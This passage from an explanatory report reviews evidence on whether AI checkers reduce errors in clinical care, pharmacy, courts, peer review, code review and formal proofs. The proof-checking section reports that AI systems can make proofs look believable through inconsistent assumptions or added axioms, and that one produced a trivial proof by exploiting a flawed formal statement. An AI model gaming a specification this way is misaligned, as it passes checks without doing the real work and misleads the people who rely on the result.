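The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them, rather than relaxing because a machine was checking their work. If so, d in the formula for the residual error rate may have been negative here. But the software assesses only the notes, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that pass its checks.

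### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial testing whether AI Consult helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

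The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

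Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a benefit.

NPR reported an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. But the raw counts show a slight increase, with an odds ratio of about 1.08. Both figures can be correct because the two groups of patients attended different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

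This can reverse a result. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, but clinic X has sicker patients, most of whom see a clinician who has the tool.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because clinic X supplies three quarters of the AI group and one quarter of the other group. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Differences between individual clinicians can distort the raw total in a similar way, since a few busy clinicians with many failures account for much of it.

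The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, and it came from the trial's main analysis. But a result that changes direction after adjustment depends more than usual on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

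The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study. A 13% reduction in failures would have meant only about 12 fewer in the AI group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

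The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, at the same chain of clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably just used AI Consult for 11 weeks. If they remembered what they had learned, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller than if the comparison group had never used the tool.

### Higher ratings and what they measure

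The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to clinicians who had the tool.

| What the panel rated | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Notes comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |

If 70% of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% were appropriate with it, not that there were 74% more good diagnoses. That would be a substantial improvement, but it might not show up as fewer failures. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many patients in primary care need little treatment, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only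 slightly.

But the three ratios are almost identical, as we would expect if fuller notes had improved the panel's impression of everything else. The tool also let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record. More specific measures of care showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.08). Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they do not rule out a benefit. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

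A better test is to have someone who has examined the patient judge the care plan. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a plan for each, then received a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Academic physicians also compared the plans for 59 patients, using only the records.

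| The same 59 patients | Academic physicians | Physicians who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The academic physicians clearly preferred the revised plans, while the physicians who had seen the patients did not. These cases were unusual: the researchers chose them partly because the treating physician had judged the original plan especially harmful. Across all 450 patients in the main comparison, treating physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The health workers said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

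Better notes can be only part of the explanation, because the academic physicians could also read the treating physician's notes and all the test results. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model had advised treating. The academics gave the revised plans more credit for this, perhaps because they understood the long-term risks better, or because the treating physicians knew that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

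The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, whether or not anyone had ordered the test, to get a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After reading the model's comments, health workers removed 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for these conditions hardly changed.

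In the anaemia results, about 11% of the patients had abnormal blood tests. The health workers failed to order a test for nearly all of them, with or without the model, and so did the physicians. A study that used the physicians' plans as its reference standard would have counted most of these omissions as correct decisions.

### Where the benefit was lost

The Kenyan trial provides unusually detailed evidence of what happened after an alert. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinician's response to each.

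| | Number of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it in part | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of those 716 they had followed at least some of it. Following only part of the advice seems to have been a more common problem than rejecting it.

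This evidence suggests that much of the possible benefit was lost between the alert and the action, the step that c represents in the formula. If only full compliance corrects an error, c is about 20%, and if partial compliance is enough, c is about 77%. Using a machine that flags half of all errors would then remove 10% of all errors in the first case and 38% in the second.

Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians did not comply because they wrote their notes after sending the patient to collect medicines, when it was awkward to change the plan. Penda responded during the earlier study by coaching clinicians to write notes during the visit and by showing them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors grew. In the later trial,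 the researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under routine conditions.

Coaching also carries a risk, because clinicians who are ranked on unresolved alerts have a reason to act on wrong alerts, or to clear alerts by editing the notes instead of changing the treatment.

Some departures from the advice may have been right, because the clinician had seen the patient and the panel saw only the records. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the model's recommendations with the treating physician's plan. Following the recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's in 53% of cases and taken it further away in 35%. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plans closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful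 ones. If the Kenyan advice was similarly mixed, following all of it would have helped patients less than the 918 favourable ratings suggest.

Errors were more common in visits the software flagged, but some errors never triggered an alert. In the earlier Kenyan study, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the software's final verdict on treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green.

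Penda recorded 12 patient safety reports during that study, and the software's advice did not cause harm in any of them. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the software had raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of these, an infant died after red alerts had recommended oxygen, though this was early in the study, when alerts did not always appear on the screen. In three other reports, the software failed to suggest a safer course.

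### Prescriptions and dispensing

A prescription is easier to check than a whole consultation because a pharmacist can compare it with the diagnosis, the patient's other medicines and the official instructions. Hospitals have long used simpler software to check prescriptions, but doctors override as many as 95% of its warnings (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*).

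One study tested a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 40 written cases containing 91 prescribing errors. Six pharmacists in Singapore found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model's help. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With the model's help, pharmacists found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they found alone. But the share of inappropriate doses they found fell from 52% to 43%, and dosing problems were among the most common errors in the test. The cases were invented, so the study could not measure patient outcomes.

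Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, randomly split 213 real prescriptions from a hospital in China into two batches. Two junior pharmacists took turns reviewing them with and without an AI system. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| Who reviewed | Inappropriate prescriptions found, of 62 | False alarms, of 151 appropriate prescriptions |
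|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| AI alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with AI | 61 | 5 |

This is close to the ideal division of labour. The software found every error, and the pharmacists dismissed most of its false alarms and only one correct flag. They also took half as long, not counting the time the software needed to prepare its results.

However, the task suited the software. In 51 of the 62 prescriptions, the error was a drug inappropriate for the recorded diagnosis, and the software was given the relevant passages from the drug's official leaflet. No group of pharmacists received those passages without the AI's verdict, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the passages alone. The sample also contained no serious drug interactions, which are among the errors a hospital would most want to catch. Liu and colleagues counted errors detected in prescriptions that the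 hospital had already issued, and did not check whether any had harmed a patient.

Amazon Pharmacy has tested an AI system, MEDIC, in live use. The pharmacy's technicians turn a doctor's directions into plain instructions, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and a pharmacist checks them before the medicine is sent. MEDIC suggests the wording to the technician and flags differences between the doctor's version and the typed one. It makes no suggestion if, for example, the frequency is missing or the wording conflicts with a database of medicines.

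Pais and colleagues report that MEDIC reduced near misses in medication directions, meaning errors that the pharmacist catches and sends back, by 33% (confidence interval 26% to 40%). They compared periods before and after the pharmacy introduced MEDIC, so other changes there could have contributed. Technicians were already using an older automated program in the earlier period.

In tests on past near misses, MEDIC flagged 95.1% of the errors, but it did less well in live use. Even the test figure is little help in estimating s, because pharmacists had already caught all of those errors without MEDIC.

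Near misses are also an ambiguous measure, because their number depends on both how many errors technicians make and how many of those pharmacists notice. Suppose technicians used to make 100 errors and pharmacists caught 90. If near misses then fell by a third, to 60, technicians may have made fewer errors, or pharmacists may have caught a smaller share of them.

| | Technicians' errors | Near misses | Errors that reach patients |
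|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After, if pharmacists still catch 90% | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| After, if pharmacists catch only 75% | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Nothing in the study suggests that Amazon's pharmacists became less careful, and the 33% reduction may well mean that fewer errors reached patients. To confirm this, the pharmacy would have to re-check a sample of the prescriptions its pharmacists had approved.

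## Documents, code and research papers

Errors in written work are easier to count than errors in a clinic, where a patient who gets better leaves little evidence of a wrong decision. A court file, research paper or program stays as it was, so researchers can go back and work out what the first checker missed. They have paid less attention to whether the finished work ends up with fewer errors.

### Court files

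If someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company that filed it can ask for a *default judgment*, which grants its claim without a trial. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the ones who have to notice that a claim is too old or that the company hasn't shown that it owns the debt. Staff have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages.

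Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They found that 4% had a defect that should have blocked the judgment, 10% had an inconsistency that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had a fault that the company should have corrected first. They worked with the court to build an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant finds the relevant passages, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and links its explanation to highlighted quotations in the file.

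In one study, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed real cases, with or without an AI assistant at random. They had up to 10 minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and time per requirement fell by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37. Unaided students were wrong on about 12% of requirements, so the assistant removed nearly half of their mistakes.

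The table covers 204 case reviews in each group. The counts of missed defects follow from the published rates.

| Requirement | Accuracy, students alone | Accuracy, students with AI | Accuracy, AI alone | Defects missed, students alone | Defects missed, students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 3 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
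| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | No defects | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 7 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

The gains in accuracy were largest, and statistically significant, in the top three rows, where a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, in which a student rejected a requirement that the company had met. The published rates imply that total mistakes fell from about 167 without the assistant to 91 with it. False alarms fell from 145 to 77, and missed defects fell from 22 to 14.

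The court, by contrast, is too lenient. It granted all 92 requests in one part of the sample, although six had a defect that should have blocked judgment. An assistant that mainly makes people less strict would change little there. Worledge and colleagues think the assistant might help court staff catch defects more than it helped the students, because the students had more time, worked from a checklist and were already stricter than the court. That is plausible, but the students caught only one more of the 11 most serious defects with the assistant than without it (9 rather than 8). Most of the fall in missed defects was in the bottom row of the table, which covers how much the debtor owes rather than whether the claim is valid.

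The experiment could have overstated the assistant's benefit because the website recorded any requirement that a student hadn't reached after 10 minutes as satisfied, which would make slow, unaided students miss more defects. But at 49 seconds per requirement, most of them would have finished in time.

Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some. The quotations may have helped, as evidence without a verdict helped the online fact-checkers described earlier. However, no group saw the quotations without the recommendation, so the study could not test this. The court had already ruled on every case, so no defendant benefited from a student's correction. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study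 with the court itself.

### Patient records and trial data

Staff at cancer centres read patients' records to find people who might qualify for a clinical trial. Ravi Parikh, in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, summarises a randomised comparison that he co-led and published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Staff who had an AI system's reading of the record were 76% accurate, against 71% for staff without it. Accuracy rose from 81% to 91% on tumour biomarkers but fell on performance status, a score for how well a patient copes with daily life.

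In interim results from 74 patients, which Clinical Trials Arena reported in 2024, the software scored 63.5% alone, staff scored 76.7% alone, and the two together scored 78.7%. So a checker can be much less accurate than people and still improve the result, if people can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Staff only partly managed this. Parikh reports that they did worse where the software was badly wrong, and that where it was right they sometimes distrusted it and did worse than it did alone. Automation bias and neglect therefore both occurred in the same trial, on different criteria.

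The software saved no time. Both groups took about 37 minutes per record. Parikh attributes this to staff spending the time checking the software's answers instead of searching for their own. Mendel.ai, which makes the software, paid for the study but had no role in the design or analysis, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*.

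The staff worked on old records, so no patient joined a trial because of a better reading. A randomised study of a different tool screened real candidates for a heart failure trial. Mass General Brigham's *AI screening for clinical trial speeds up enrollment* reports faster eligibility decisions and faster enrolment than with manual screening. The eligibility rate was 20.4% with the tool and 12.7% without it, according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. This is a real benefit, but it could come from speed alone, because staff who get through more records find more eligible patients even if they misjudge the same share.

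Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) report much larger gains in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning*. All three work for Octozi, which makes the software they tested. Ten experienced reviewers looked for planted discrepancies in data for invented patients, such as a drug that didn't suit the side effect it was meant to treat. They got 54.7% of their classifications wrong with a spreadsheet and 8.5% wrong with Octozi. They also correctly handled about six times as many items in 30 minutes with Octozi.

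Every reviewer used the spreadsheet first, so practice could explain some of the gain. They got a 10-minute briefing before the spreadsheet task, but a tutorial and a practice dataset with known discrepancies before using Octozi. Switching to Octozi also changed the whole working environment, so some of the benefit may come from a better data layout.

The spreadsheet result looks odd. The published percentages imply that the reviewers classified 75 items with the spreadsheet and correctly passed only about five as clean, compared with about 109 of 224 with Octozi. Experienced reviewers are unlikely to have wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten of the clean items they looked at. It is more likely that reviewers using a spreadsheet record only what looks wrong, not what they pass. If so, the 54.7% leaves out most of their correct decisions. Sensitivity, which barely differed (85% with the spreadsheet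 and 89% with Octozi), would be unreliable for the same reason.

### Research papers

An AI checker can find real errors in published papers, but the literature becomes more accurate only if someone corrects them. *To Err Is Human* is good evidence that AI can find such errors. Its researchers confirmed 263 mistakes, all in papers that had already passed peer review, so human checking had missed them. They judged 86 of the mistakes substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. In one paper, the stated size of a dataset was a hundred times too large.

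The checker's positive predictive value of 83% may not hold for ordinary papers. The researchers chose the 60 papers because the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in each, and they judged its flags themselves. They measured its 60% sensitivity to planted errors on only five papers, which they had co-written and altered in several ways. The checker did best on planted errors in mathematics (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%).

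The checker raised an average of 4.7 flags per paper across 2,500 papers. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Many mistakes evidently remain after peer review. But the study counted flags on finished papers and did not measure corrections to them. The checker proposed a correct fix for 76% of the mistakes and a wrong one or none for the rest, so an author who accepted every suggestion could introduce new errors.

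Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared 12 AI systems on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors, from subtle ones, such as a changed sign on a minor term, to blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
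| Skepthical (several models with checking tools) | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 12% | 11% |
| OpenReviewer-8B (small model trained on past reviews) | 1% | 2% |

AI peer review systems evidently range from catching most planted errors to catching almost none. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Skepthical's clearest advantage was in astrophysics citations, where it found 47% of the errors and no other system found more than 27%. It did better there because it has to fetch and read each cited paper. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could also have fetched the papers but never did. Fetching papers made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

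For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on copies without planted errors were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A mathematical objection also takes an author far longer to dismiss than a claim about a typing mistake.

Zubeldia and colleagues developed Skepthical themselves. A panel of AI models decided which planted errors each review caught, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. No human referees read the papers, so the benchmark can rank AI reviewers but can't show whether any of them would add to a human review.

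The largest field trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), gave reviewers for ICLR, another AI conference, AI feedback on their reviews. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Being selected for feedback added an average of 14 words to a review, and researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative.

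This is strong evidence that reviewers act on such feedback, since the conference randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive it. But the system commented on the reviews, not on errors in the papers, and it did not suggest new criticisms, so it would not have helped a reviewer who had missed a faulty proof. Clearer reviews may still lead authors to fix more errors, but the trial did not measure this.

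*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing corrected papers. Its method, OSVerify, separates finding a possible error from judging it, much like the three-step proofreader for radiology reports. A model first searches the whole argument, then smaller pieces of it, for possible errors. In separate calls, it judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the argument.

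The researchers first tested the method on competition problems with known answers. A fairly weak model rejected 70% of the invalid solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. When the same model voted repeatedly on whole solutions, it rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested on.

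They then ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that announced solutions to major mathematical problems. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held. It also found mistakes in papers under review or already in leading journals, and some authors revised their papers as a result. In another case it found an error that people and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI models had missed. Some papers therefore contain fewer errors now, but without a count of the false alarms or of the errors that OSVerify missed, nobody can say how much more accurate papers would become if every author used it.

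### Code review

Software teams usually have a second programmer read each change before it goes into the product. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, then a leading model, to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the training rewarded the model for finding the bugs. The resulting critics caught more bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided.

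The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust them to write longer, more thorough critiques, which caught more real bugs but included more imaginary ones, the same trade-off as lowering a threshold. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They made the second check more useful by filtering out some of the critic's false alarms. The experiment tested single answers from an AI assistant, not changes to a large product, and the models are now old.

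Studies of working software teams are larger but mostly measure how developers respond. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covers 54,713 review comments by three AI agents in 341 code repositories. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers automated reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both use real code and real deadlines, which experiments lack. But a change made after a comment may not correct an error. Suppose developers act on 40 comments. If 30 of the changes fix bugs, eight only tidy the code and two create bugs, the program has 28 fewer bugs. If five fix bugs, 30 tidy the code and five create bugs, the number of bugs stays the same, even though developers acted on the same share of comments.

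Comparing a team's bugs before and after it adopts an AI reviewer has another problem, because AI now also writes much of the code. Teams may produce more code, with different kinds of errors, and understand it less well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with developers at a large multinational company who had reviewed code professionally before AI-written code reached them. Such developers can describe how their work has changed, but they can't tell from memory which effects came from the AI reviewer and which from AI-written code. Outside researchers might be able to separate these effects using company records, if they had access to them. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which covers the review of AI-written changes at scale, says employee contract law prevents the release of its data even in anonymous form.

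A team that uses AI reviewers has to decide whether to run one model twice or two different models once each. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
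| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |

The mixed pair found 82 of the same 145 errors as in the bottom row, slightly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, but the difference could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer here. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another developer, scored no better than a fresh session of Claude.

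The two models' misses overlapped more than chance would predict. Reviewing alone, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They had 65 misses in common, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

The measurements are also rough. A program checked whether each review had found an error, and it could credit a review for naming the right line even if the explanation was wrong. It also compared the wording of each review with descriptions in Korean. Two thirds of the Claude reviews in this comparison were in English, while most of GPT-5.4's were in Korean, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. That would exaggerate the benefit of adding another model. Song acknowledges these weaknesses. No people reviewed the same work for comparison.

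### Machine-checked proof

All the checkers so far read roughly as a person does, and can accept an argument that merely looks right. A *proof checker* is a program that checks a theorem and its proof after a person or an AI system has written them in a formal language such as Lean. It accepts each step only if the step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. It is therefore unlikely to miss the gaps in logic that a human referee may miss by letting a familiar claim pass without proof.

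In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, supervised by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in published arguments that specialists had relied on for years.

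Even a short proof can contain a gap that goes unnoticed for decades. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom Math's system found that Robert Aumann had stated an assumption in a famous 1976 proof without proving it. When Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about the gap, they assumed that Aumann must have known about it. Human readers can easily trust an author in this way, but that trust can't logically justify a step in a proof.

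A proof checker can't judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose a theorem should cover every whole number above 5, but a slip adds the condition that the number is also below 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that establishes nothing about the numbers above 5. Jason Rute (2025), on the Lean community's forum, lists inconsistent assumptions of this sort among the ways an AI system can make a proof look believable when it isn't. He also warns about added axioms, each of which makes a proof much harder to trust. At the time he considered such exploits rare.

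A checked proof can be logically sound without solving the intended problem. For example, the company Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, produced a checked proof of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 480. The mathematician John Baez explains that the proof was trivial because it relied on an error in the problem's formal statement.

This is the shared specification problem from the section on shared errors. s is close to 100% for a gap in the logic, far higher than for any reader, but zero for a wrong statement. People have to do all the checking of statements, but that is much less to check. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can compare that line with its formal version in minutes, without following the proof.

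The classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) takes more care because its statement depends on many definitions. If a definition is too broad, a valid proof may establish a weaker theorem than mathematicians think. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a formal statement that included the 26 exceptional groups, most of them defined by explicit lists of rules. That early version also used an axiom that allows any theorem to stand without proof. This is sensible when drafting a statement, but a "checked" proof would be worthless if it still relied on that axiom.

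Readers can check a Lean proof for added axioms and unproved steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's model Claude completed the proof in about 11 days, using only Lean's three standard axioms and leaving no step unproved.

The checker can also have bugs. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits described one in Lean that made it accept a bogus few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug does not make Anthropic's proof wrong, and anyone can rerun that proof on a repaired version, which is easier than repeating most other checks.

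### How far each study goes

To show that a machine check leaves fewer errors in real work, a study would need to use errors that arose naturally, include a group of people working without the machine, and check the finished product for remaining errors.

| Study | Natural or planted errors | People working without AI | Followed to the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues, court files | Natural | Yes | No, the court had already ruled |
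| Parikh, cancer-trial eligibility | Natural | Yes | No, old records |
| Mass General Brigham, heart-trial screening | Natural | Yes | Yes, to enrolment |
| Purri and colleagues, trial data | Planted | Yes, but always first | No |
| *To Err Is Human*, papers | Natural for flags, planted for sensitivity | No | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, papers | Planted | No | No |
| Thakkar and colleagues, peer reviews | Errors in papers not counted | Yes | To the revised reviews, not the papers |
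| Nie and colleagues, mathematics papers | Natural | No | Some authors revised their papers |
| OpenAI's critics, code | Both | Yes | No |
| *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, code | Natural | No | To developers' responses, not the remaining bugs |
| Song, code and documents | Planted | No | No |
| Axiom Math, mathematical proof | Natural | No | Yes, in the formal version |

Only the heart-trial screening study has all three. It reported gains in speed and enrolment, but did not report a reduction in the number of patients staff wrongly included or excluded. The experiments with the clearest gains in accuracy ended before any correction affected a defendant or a patient.

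The missing comparison group matters least for mathematics, because a repaired proof is clearly better than a broken one and the repair lasts. It matters more for courts and software teams, which handle new work every day and whose staff may check that work differently once they have AI help.

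## Counting the errors that every checker missed

A study with natural errors, a comparison group and access to the finished work still has to establish which finished items are wrong. Most studies look for errors only among items that a checker flagged. If the person and the machine both pass a wrong item, the study counts it as correct, so it can report success even if every error that both missed is still in the finished work.

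The German screening study by Lehnen and colleagues did much else well, but it could not count the cancers that every checker missed. Two radiologists and an AI system together found 115 of 115 cancers. They could not have scored less than 100%, because a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it, and she had a biopsy only if one of the three had flagged her mammogram; everyone else counted as healthy.

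Lehnen and colleagues quote a sensitivity of about 70% to 72% for the German programme as a whole, which also uses two radiologists. If the 105 cancers that the two radiologists found were 70% of the total, there were 150 cancers. In that case, the software raised sensitivity from 70% to 77%, and 35 women with cancer still received a normal result. Some of those tumours may have been invisible on any mammogram, but staff who believed the programme had reached 100% sensitivity would have no reason to look for them.

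### When nobody checks the unflagged items

Medical statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates it with a test on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. Doctors check whether each person the test flags is actually ill, but they check only one in ten of the others and then leave the unchecked people out of the calculation.

| | Doctors check everyone | Doctors check all flagged people and a tenth of the rest |
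|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

Positive predictive value is 47% in both columns because it depends only on flagged people. This is why many studies of AI checkers can report a sound positive predictive value without reporting sensitivity. If researchers count the unchecked people as healthy, as in the German study, specificity looks slightly too high instead of far too low, but sensitivity is still inflated.

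Alonzo also describes a real example in which doctors gave 487 patients with chest pain an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. They then examined the arteries directly in 62.5% of the patients with a positive test and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the patients they examined, the test had flagged 43 of the 58 who had the disease, or 74%.

Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. It scales up each group separately:

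- Of the 50 examined patients with a positive test, 43 had the disease. At that rate, about 69 of all 80 patients with a positive test had it.
- Of the 28 examined patients with a negative test, 15 had the disease. At that rate, about 218 of all 407 patients with a negative test had it.
- The corrected sensitivity is 69/(69 + 218), or 24%.

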